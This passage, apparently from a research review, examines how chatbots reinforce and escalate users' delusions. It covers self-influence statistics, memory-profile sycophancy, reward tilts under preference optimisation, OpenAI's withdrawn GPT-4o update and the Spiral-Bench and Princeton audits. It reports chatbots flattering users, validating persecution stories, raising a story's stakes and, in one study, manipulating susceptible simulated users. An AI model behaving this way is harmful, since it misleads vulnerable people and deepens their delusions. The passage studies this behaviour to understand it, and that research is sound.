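A larger λ means faster decay. The half-life is the number of turns in which half of the influence fades. To get the pathway's push on the next message, the model multiplies the total by a coefficient. It measures the push in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a push of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. Each speaker also has a baseline, and the two pathways that lead to a speaker add to it:

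log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + (coefficient × total for the first pathway) + (coefficient × total for the second)

The researchers fitted these quantities to the logs. The last column of the table shows the average push that had built up by each message.

| Pathway | Coefficient | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
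| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

With the published averages, a user's delusional message raises the log-odds that the chatbot's next reply will be delusional by about 1.25, multiplying the odds by 3.5. A delusional reply from the chatbot raises the log-odds for its own next reply by about 0.95, multiplying the odds by 2.6. One reply later, the user's message adds only 0.28, while the chatbot's still adds 0.73. The coefficient of 5.68 makes the user's influence look larger than it is because the formula applies the decay before a message has any effect.

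The same averages show how a spiral could sustain itself. A chatbot in this sample endorses a delusion in about 7% of replies at baseline. One delusional message from the user raises that to 21% for the next reply. After ten delusional replies in a row, the chance that the next will be delusional is about 77%, even if the user has said nothing delusional during that run. One non-delusional reply lowers that chance to 57%, and a second lowers it to 41%.

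Across all the conversations, the chatbot's self-influence was the largest of the four. It exceeded 2 log-odds, which multiplies the odds more than sevenfold, at 25.8% of chatbot messages, while the user's influence on the chatbot exceeded that level at only 3.2%. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it. This would also help explain why ChatGPT kept supporting the theory when Brooks questioned it.

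The researchers also tested whether chatbots merely echo their users by refitting the statistical model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. The one-way version fitted significantly worse (χ² = 2,988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001), but with some 181,000 user messages, even a small improvement passes such a test. Restoring the pathway raises the probability that the statistical model assigns to each correct label by an average of about 0.8%.

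### Why prediction is not proof of cause

The test shows that a chatbot's messages help predict what the user will say next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not prove that the chatbot's messages cause what the user says. A sleepless, excited user might write in a way that draws delusional replies at night, then become more delusional by morning for reasons unrelated to those replies. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Settling the question would require an experiment that deliberately encouraged delusions in some users, which would be unethical.

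The figures for self-influence have a similar weakness. The statistical model gives each user's chatbot one baseline for all of that user's conversations. If a user discusses recipes in one chat and a cosmic theory in another, one delusional reply predicts the next simply because both belong to the chat about the theory. The estimate of self-influence would include that correlation. The labelling may also inflate the estimate, since the language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, and an ambiguous reply probably looks more delusional after three delusional messages.

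Researchers could test this pathway without human subjects by taking a saved conversation, replacing some of the chatbot's delusional replies with sober ones, and letting the model continue. Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, their filler test, on everyday conversations, and its results make a causal effect more plausible here.

Like the sycophancy scores for Brooks's chat, the labels do not measure whether the story grew. High self-influence means only that the chatbot kept endorsing delusions. The researchers also did not model refusals and corrections, so their figures cannot show what happens when a user or a chatbot argues against the delusion.

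### What carries over into a new chat

Mehta and colleagues' model resets every running total to zero when a new conversation starts. This is reasonable if the chatbot's input also starts empty. But many chatbots now keep a memory profile, a short summary of information about the user from earlier chats, and add it to the input of later chats.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) from MIT and Penn State studied the effects of such leftovers. They asked 38 students to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries.

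The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Another model made these judgements and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The models answered with no context, with a student's full history, or with a memory profile drawn from that history. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

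| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. GPT 5.1 did not show the same effect.

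The researchers also tried conversations that another chatbot had generated, which contained nothing about the student. These still raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a news article about the study, Jain says that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that filler stopped particular mistakes from carrying over, because a long input could make a model more agreeable in general without passing on any particular story.

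Content did matter for a second kind of sycophancy, in which a model explains political issues from the user's point of view. Students rated explanations that two of the models gave with and without the students' history as context. History alone made no significant difference. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the history.

The study is relevant to escalation mainly because it shows that a few lines of memory can change how a model answers an unrelated question. The students' conversations were not chosen for containing stories, though, and excusing someone's bad manners is very different from narrative escalation. In the toy calculation, a memory profile describing the user as having made a historic discovery might raise the starting odds of a thriller from 1:50 to 1:5. The thriller would then become the more likely kind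 after three turns instead of six, and a new chat would not give the user the fresh start it seems to offer.

### From staying in the story to raising the stakes

The conditioning argument explains why a model stays in the story. It does not explain the first few increases in the stakes, but it can explain why escalation continues after them. If each of the last ten turns raised the stakes, another increase fits the pattern.

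One possible explanation is the shape of the stories in the training text. If thrillers on the web usually build towards a climax, then a model that continues a text as a thriller should do the same. This predicts that models will also write stories with rising tension when someone simply asks for a story. Several studies have looked at such stories, and most found the opposite.

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) reports on 11,800 stories generated with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. Nearly all had the same plot. The main character lives in or returns to a small town, where reviving old traditions and holding a community event solves a minor problem. The prompts asked for a "potential" Norwegian story, Angolan story and so on, which may have encouraged plots about heritage and festivals. Even so, a model with a strong tendency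 to write thrillers would have put more danger in them.

Model-written stories also differ from human fiction in their timing. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found that GPT-4 reached the last two major turning points of its stories too early. Its stories were less suspenseful than human ones, and the gap widened after the midpoint, when a thriller would be building suspense.

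*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a story's tension by how hard it is to guess the ending. After each sentence, a language model wrote 100 possible endings, and a second model counted how many didn't match what really happened. On average, 76.5% of guesses were wrong for stories from The New Yorker, compared with 63.0% for stories by ten leading models. Two collections of amateur fiction also had higher averages than the models' stories. In the last fifth of the story, the figures were 60.7% for The New Yorker and 21.5% for the models.

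This measure captures how unpredictable a story's ending is, not how high its stakes are, so a story in which the hero must save the world, and obviously will, would score low even as its stakes rose. Two other findings, on mood and relationships, also suggest that models' stories are calm. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that models' science fiction leaned towards friendly relationships and lacked the drama of human stories. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that AI-written stories tend to be very positive and low in excitement.

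The survey also describes a finding that fits delusional spirals better. In stories about people living in a country where they aren't citizens, ChatGPT and Gemini repeatedly used the hero's journey, a plot in which an ordinary person leaves home, faces trials and succeeds. A user who becomes the hero of such a plot can expect encouragement and eventual success, but the plot doesn't necessarily include a threat to the world's banks.

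Together, these studies are evidence against the idea that models escalate because they learned from stories whose tension rises, but they do not rule it out. The models studied had been through later stages of training, which may have weakened what they learned in pretraining. Also, a model that writes cosy stories by default might still write a tense one after forty turns about encryption and surveillance.

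A chat also differs from a short story in having no set ending. A model that resolves problems too quickly gives a short story a dull ending, but in a chat the user writes back and the conversation needs a new subject. Brooks's story might have ended with the cracked encryption keys, but it soon moved on to warnings and surveillance. Resolving problems early could therefore lead to escalation in a long chat, if each new problem has to be larger than the last to hold interest. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same premise twice, once as a request for a complete story and once as a forty-turn conversation with a neutral partner, and comparing how far the stakes rise.

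Even then, something would have to make the model more likely to reply with the larger problem than with a smaller one or a practical test. Sui and colleagues observe that when AI judges do assess a story's tension, they tend to reward surface signs of drama, such as urgent language, without checking whether the story withholds anything. A reward model with the same weakness could teach a chatbot to sound urgent regardless of its plots.

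## Whether preference optimisation rewards escalation

Preference optimisation could explain why a model moves towards larger problems rather than smaller ones or practical tests. If escalating replies score higher than plain ones, training makes them more common. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of this for agreement, and it applies equally to escalation. They know much less about whether escalating replies score higher.

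### How training changes the mix of replies

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, begins with the trade-off described earlier between raising the average reward and staying close to the starting model. If training solved this trade-off perfectly, it would multiply the probability of every possible reply by a weight that depends on its reward:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × r) ÷ Z

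Here r is the reply's reward, and Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the starting model's replies, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. β is the pressure to raise the reward. It is the reciprocal of the β in the earlier formula, so a larger β now means a bigger change from the starting model.

In this idealised form, a reply that the starting model would never write keeps its probability of zero, so training can only make existing kinds of reply more or less common.

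The first theorem gives the size of the change. Let g be 1 for replies that have some trait and 0 for all others. Then:

change in the trait's share of replies = covariance of g and exp(β × r) ÷ Z

The covariance is positive when replies with the trait tend to have larger weights than the rest, and the trait then becomes more common. For a yes-or-no trait, the result also has a more revealing form:

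change = p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it) ÷ Z

If p is the share of replies that had the trait before training, p × (1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Training therefore changes a model little when nearly all or almost none of its replies had the trait beforehand.

Under weak pressure, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, so comparing average weights is nearly the same as comparing average rewards. The reward tilt is the average reward of replies with a trait minus the average reward of replies without it. At least under weak pressure, a positive tilt makes the trait more common and a negative tilt makes it rarer.

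### A worked example

The theorem holds for any trait with a bounded measure, so g can mark whether a reply escalates a story. In an invented example, 30% of the starting model's possible replies at some point in a conversation escalate. Each escalating reply has a reward of 1.0, each plain reply has a reward of 0.5, and β is 2.

An escalating reply then has a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and a plain one exp(1), or 2.72. The escalating replies contribute 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 to the total and the plain ones 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90. After training, the escalating share is 2.22 ÷ 4.12, or about 54%.

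The table varies the pressure, the direction of the tilt and the starting share.

| β | Tilt of +0.5, starting at 30% | Tilt of −0.5, starting at 30% | Tilt of +0.5, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 21% | 3% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% | 5% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% | 13% |

If plain replies have the higher reward, the same training makes escalation rarer, because the direction of the change depends only on which replies the reward favours. The last column also shows that a model that hardly ever escalates before training may still not escalate often afterwards, even when the reward favours escalation.

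A developer who checks only average rewards can wrongly predict the effect of strong pressure, because exp(β × r) grows so fast that a few very high scores dominate. Suppose every plain reply has a reward of 1.0, while nine in ten escalating replies have 0.5 and the tenth, a gripping one, has 3.0. Escalating replies then average only 0.75, so the tilt is negative. At β = 0.5 their share falls from 30% to 29%. At β = 2 it rises to 71%, and nearly all of that share is gripping replies.

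Reward models can also influence replies without any training. In best-of-N, a program draws N replies from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues derive a matching formula:

change in the trait's share = N × covariance of g and U^(N − 1)

U is the fraction of the model's replies that score no higher than a given reply, so only the ranking matters. In the first example, a set of four draws contains at least one escalating reply 76% of the time, and an escalating reply is then chosen whether its lead is 0.01 or 0.5. In practice, the scores of escalating and other replies overlap, so four draws would normally have a smaller effect.

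### How raters' choices become a tilt

The tilt comes from mixed pairs, in which one reply escalates and the other doesn't, because a rater choosing between two replies that both escalate, or two that don't, cannot favour escalation as such. Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that raters choose the reply with the trait in each mixed pair, then average them. If the reward formula can reproduce raters' choices exactly, this average equals the tilt. The tilt of 0.5 in the worked example would arise if raters picked the escalating reply over the plain one about 62% of the time, a fairly mild preference.

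Raters can choose escalation more often than not without preference optimisation rewarding it. Suppose they choose the escalating reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They then choose escalation in 54% of cases, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, at about −0.09, because the log-odds for the tenth pair are so strongly negative. A few replies alarming enough to put off almost every rater could therefore outweigh a general preference for escalation.

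Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. The same may apply to stories about the user. A stranger paid to rate a message about the user's discovery of a threat to the world's banks may find it absurd, while the user, who has spent a week on the discovery, gives it a thumbs-up.

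### Tilts that researchers have measured

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement scores higher in practice, using factual questions to which a user adds a wrong belief or a challenge. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 128 replies, 64 under instructions to support the user's position and 64 under instructions to correct it. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

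Agreement scored higher on average than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer by asking "Are you sure?" Although this is a minority of prompts, favouring a falsehood this often is still a serious fault in a reward model.

The instructions may account for some of these preferences. A model told to support the user probably writes more warmly and confidently than one told to check the facts, and reward models may prefer that style regardless of what the answer says. The reward models are also small and openly available, whereas commercial developers often use much larger ones.

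The second experiment applied best-of-N to replies from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive tilt and less common on those with a negative tilt. The theorem makes a result like this very likely, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the replies. Beyond this, the experiment showed that a tilt measured on replies written for the purpose also predicted the reward model's choices among another model's ordinary replies. A version of that other model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' errors more often than the version it started from.

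These were short exchanges about trivia. Scoring 64 escalating and 64 plain replies at the same point in a long conversation would measure the tilt towards escalation on which premise 3 depends. No one appears to have published such a measurement, so the evidence for the premise comes from what people and reward models prefer in related cases.

### Whether people prefer validation

Researchers suspected a link between human feedback and sycophancy well before the delusional spirals of 2025. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. The following year, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the few users who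 were susceptible while behaving normally with the others. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested people's preferences in two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

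People rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions, and their trust in it was 6 to 9% higher. In the live experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic version also felt 25% more in the right about the conflict and were 10% less willing to repair it.

The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery over ordinary honesty, because Cheng and colleagues instructed the other version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Someone who prefers a flattering model to a hostile one might rate a fair-minded model just as highly as the flattering one. The participants also did not seem to recognise the flattery, since they described the sycophantic model as objective about as often as the critical one. Telling raters to penalise flattery would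 do little good if they can't recognise it.

The two experiments offer weak evidence against the conjecture that people are most biased when they rate replies to their own prompts. The preference was no larger among people discussing their own conflicts than among those imagining someone else's. But one group read a single message and the other held a conversation, so the results aren't directly comparable.

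### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One commercial case connects user approval to a change in a model's behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

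The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In terms of the theorem, the tilt of the combined reward changed because the weights of its parts changed.

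OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because favourable ratings from a small group suggested that users liked it. User approval can't serve as a test for sycophancy if users approve of sycophantic behaviour.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. The update also cannot alone explain Allan Brooks's spiral, because OpenAI had restored the earlier version of GPT-4o by about 29 April and Brooks did not ask about pi until 6 May. A model with the main reward signal back in place still told him that he had broken modern encryption.

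### Human preference data in more detail

Larger collections of ratings give a weaker result than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. Another language model scored how far each reply went along with the user and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

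The first number in each row of the table is the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable reply was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable reply was preferred. The second number is calculated the same way for inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needed challenging.

| Dataset | Lead for agreeable replies | Lead for inappropriate agreement |
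|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open platform) | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

Most of the preference for agreement thus disappears once the count excludes cases where the user was right. With two other language models as graders, agreeable replies also had a modest lead in every dataset. A small lead can still matter because optimisation amplifies it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

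Some results concern subjects common in delusional spirals. When users made disputed claims about the nature of AI, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 11.1 points in HH-RLHF and 12.1 points in Chatbot Arena, but Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 3.2 points. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, Community Alignment's raters leaned towards the less agreeable reply by 7.7 points. The other two datasets had too few such cases to measure a preference.

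The stakes of the user's claim had no consistent effect on the preference for agreement. Between low and high stakes, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. This comparison measures the importance of the user's claim, not whether a reply makes it sound more important. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general human preference for agreement when the stakes are high.

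### Agreement without escalation

If a reward model rewards only agreement, it gives the same score to "Yes, that is a lovely pattern" and "Yes, and it threatens the world's banks".

Preference optimisation could still encourage escalation if escalating replies agree with the user more often. Suppose the reward in the worked example is 0.5 for agreement and nothing for raising the stakes, and that 90% of escalating replies agree with the user, compared with 60% of plain ones. At β = 2, the escalating share rises from 30% to 35%, far less than the rise to 54% when the reward is for escalation itself. Sycophancy could therefore account for some escalation, but a large effect would need either much stronger optimisation pressure or a separate preference for drama.

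Evidence is mixed on whether raters prefer replies that accept the user's story. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies validated users' feelings more and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Accepting the framing is the closest of these traits to staying inside a story. If raters don't reward it in ordinary advice, something else is needed to explain why models stay inside a user's story.

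Preferring validation may not be a fault. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy, objects that the *ELEPHANT* measures count warmth as sycophancy. A reply can acknowledge that someone is frightened without confirming that a government agency is following them.

A training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is more relevant to stories. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for a language-model judge, with one set rewarding each value, such as supportiveness, empathy or "narrative integrity", and another rewarding its opposite. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judge's scores for 1,000 steps and tested it on claims written to elicit agreement.

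Although none of the instructions mentioned flattery, the model trained towards narrative integrity agreed inappropriately 4.66 percentage points more often than the one trained towards its opposite. This was the second-largest gap among 20 values, behind supportiveness at 5.98 points. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000, as one would expect if optimisation amplifies a bias.

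The researchers chose these 20 values because they were likely to have such an effect, and 20 values picked at random gave gaps in both directions. The experiment also measured agreement, not whether the model told bigger stories. Still, it suggests that a developer could reward a harmless-sounding quality, such as keeping a narrative intact, and unintentionally make the model offer less correction.

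### Approval of grandiose conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement, using Anthropic's data on its own chatbot, Claude. The researchers used an automated system to check 1.5 million conversations for signs that they might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for distorting beliefs. In some of these, Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution or a user's grand spiritual identity with emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED".

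The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those that might distort values or actions. If a developer turned such ratings into a reward without correcting for this, the reward would probably favour whatever those interactions had in common.

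These conversations may not have escalation in common, because the category of distorted beliefs includes false claims that involve no story. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and people delighted by a discovery may be more likely to do so than people who have begun to doubt it. Most importantly, the ratings don't show how the same users would have rated a sober reply at the same point, and that comparison is needed to establish a tilt towards escalation.

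User ratings are only one possible source of reward. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Training it to favour honesty had therefore not removed the problem, but this finding alone does not show whether the model favoured or disfavoured such replies on average.

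### Judging one reply at a time

Raters usually compare single replies rather than whole conversations, but they can still reward escalation if they slightly prefer the more exciting reply at each step. If the worked example applied unchanged at 40 successive turns, the story would escalate at about 22 of them instead of 12, without any rater having approved the overall change from a number pattern to a threat against the banks.

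A prompt in the theorem can be an entire conversation, so the tilt can differ from one point in the conversation to the next. It might be negative in the first few messages, when a leap to world-changing claims looks silly, and positive after two hundred messages that have built up to those claims. It could also be negative at message 200 if the rater hasn't read the earlier messages and is appalled by what it says. The direction probably depends on who does the rating and how much of the conversation they read.

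Having people rate a longer exchange does not necessarily correct the bias. Participants in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues gave their ratings after eight rounds and still preferred the sycophantic version. Thumbs ratings from Claude's users also applied to entire conversations. Eight rounds is very short compared with Brooks's three weeks, though, and the timing of a rating matters. Brooks might well have approved of ChatGPT's replies on 13 May, but by the end of the month he felt betrayed by them.

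OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its withdrawn update. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Whether the habit is older than preference training

Models may already be sycophantic before preference optimisation begins, which is another challenge to premise 3. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's stated opinion, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives each model's sycophancy score after instruction tuning and again after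 preference optimisation.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with an opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference optimisation raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. Every model's score after instruction tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference optimisation.

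These results are compatible with the theorem, which predicts small changes when a trait is nearly universal. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time before preference optimisation, so even a sizeable tilt could raise that rate only slightly. Yang and colleagues also found signs of a tilt in the training data. They measured sycophancy using a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, and preferred replies scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families. Yet test scores sometimes fell after training on those data, so this measure of tilt does not predict every test result.

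Preference optimisation might indirectly affect the earlier stages of training. Developers often use stronger chatbots to write the example replies for instruction tuning, and those chatbots have been through preference optimisation. A small model trained on these replies could pick up the chatbots' habits. Yang and colleagues cannot trace this influence because the makers of the stronger chatbots don't publish their training recipes. The three models they tested are also far smaller than the ones people talk to every day.

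None of the three tests involves a story. Escalation is presumably much rarer than agreement in a model that has only had instruction tuning, so it has more room to increase and could respond differently to the same preference data. Researchers could check this by having the released versions of these models from each training stage continue the same long conversations.

Such a check would also have to include the training stages after preference optimisation. The largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final round of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Replacing human preferences with checkable rewards therefore does not guarantee that a model will agree with users less readily.

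## How strongly tested models escalate

According to Premise 1, models tend to continue and heighten a story that includes the user. Researchers can test this by giving a model a conversation and scoring its replies, even if they don't know how the model acquired its habits. They have used three test designs, which detect different things.

In a live test, the model holds a whole conversation with a scripted or simulated user, usually a second language model prompted to play a part. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so the test can show a model building up a story from an innocent beginning. However, the outcome depends heavily on how the simulated user behaves.

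In a replay test, researchers take a real conversation, stop it after one of the user's messages and have the tested model write the next reply. They score that reply, discard it, and move on to the user's next message in the original conversation. All models receive the same input and the user is a real person, but another chatbot wrote the earlier replies.

A matched test compares pairs of conversations that differ in one feature, such as whether a distressed user also holds a delusion. Researchers can then tell whether a model failed because of the delusion or would have failed anyway.

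### Spiral-Bench and its simulated seeker

Several later studies build on *Spiral-Bench* (2025), a live test by independent researcher Sam Paech. In it, Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The opening messages cover six subjects, including conspiracies, mania, AI consciousness and half-formed theories.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to Kimi K2, which plays the seeker. The seeker may follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but should not start it, which leaves most of the escalation to the tested model. The seeker must also decline to run code and avoid claiming to do things in the real world, whereas Allan Brooks ran code and wrote to experts. These restrictions let almost no outside evidence into the conversation, so any growth in the claims will go beyond the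 evidence.

A judge model, GPT-5, picks out each instance of a listed behaviour and rates its strength from 1 to 3. The list has separate entries for "emotional or narrative escalation", sycophancy and delusion reinforcement, so researchers can see whether the three rise and fall together.

The main result is a safety score from 0 to 100 that combines all the behaviours. GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4 at the benchmark's launch in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. These results predate all of the current leading models. They are also not escalation scores, because a model could lose points for claiming to be conscious or giving harmful advice.

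A model's score in a live test also depends on the simulated user. Hua (2025) tested models with a different set of personas in *AI Induced Psychosis* and found that Claude 4 Sonnet did quite well, although it had done poorly on Spiral-Bench. Hua concludes that the model was susceptible to the seeker in particular.

### The Princeton audit

Kirgis, Paech and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, adapted Spiral-Bench for an audit published in April 2026. They wanted to know whether tests through the API, which lets software send text straight to a model, give the same results as tests on the ChatGPT website, which most people use. OpenAI presents the API versions they chose as matching the models in ChatGPT in its documentation.

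They used 14 of the opening messages and tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the website, research assistants copied each message by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT. Two research assistants and GPT-5 each graded every reply. A reply's score for a behaviour is the total strength of every instance of that behaviour, so one moderate instance (2) and one mild instance (1) of escalation give a score of 3. The table shows the human graders' average score per reply.

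| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| De-escalation | 0.14 | 0.65 | 1.63 | 1.04 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o escalated a great deal, averaging 1.73 on the website, which is close to one moderate instance in every reply. In one conversation about vaccines, it praised the user for mapping a "structural blind spot", then offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about mishandled vials, and then the company's fake denial. The memo was labelled as fiction, but by then the user had taken on the role of an investigator with a growing dossier.

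GPT-5's escalation score on the website was about a sixth of GPT-4o's. Each average comes from only 14 conversations, so the margins of error are wide, but the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (0.9 to 2.5 for GPT-4o and 0.05 to 0.5 for GPT-5). It is less clear that GPT-4o escalates more through the API than on the website, because the API's interval of 2.0 to 4.0 overlaps with the website's. For all negative behaviours together, GPT-4o's API score was 1.7 times its website score. Hidden instructions or safety filters on the website might explain the difference, but the audit cannot identify the cause.

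Between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the website, escalation dropped by 84% and sycophancy by only 53%. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can reduce one more than the other, though the labels are rough. The two human graders' scores correlated at 0.45 for escalation and only 0.21 for sycophancy, and when the graders disagreed, one often marked as delusion reinforcement what the other had marked as escalation.

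The averages also don't show how the scores changed over time. On the website, the two models had similar escalation scores for the first few turns, then moved far apart in the second half of the conversation. A five-turn test would have missed most of the difference. One assistant noted that GPT-4o spent the first five turns calming a manic user and recommending professional help, then began to escalate rapidly at about turn 7. According to notes on GPT-5, it reinforced delusions early on but later urged the user to get help.

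GPT-5's escalation score averaged 0.28 but varied widely between conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.44. It behaved much more like GPT-4o in open-ended intellectual exploration than in conversations about conspiracies or mania. That result comes from very few conversations, but Brooks's spiral also began as intellectual exploration, with no obvious sign of illness for a safety measure to detect.

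A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with Paech's from August, using the same 14 opening messages and grades given by GPT-5. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour in August, and a similar imbalance towards positive behaviour in October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on 3 October the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The timing of that update fits the change in GPT-5's results, but any connection between them is a guess.

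The audit supports premise 1 for GPT-4o. But it tested only two models, with a simulated user that nobody has calibrated against real users, and its 20 turns are a tiny fraction of Brooks's conversation. Its definition of escalation includes a more emotional tone as well as a bigger story, and does not require the user to have a role in the story.

### Replaying real spirals

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the replay approach on transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm. They cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages and kept the 589 in which the original chatbot clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours. At each user message, the tested model received the original window up to that point and wrote a reply, which GPT-5.1 judged.

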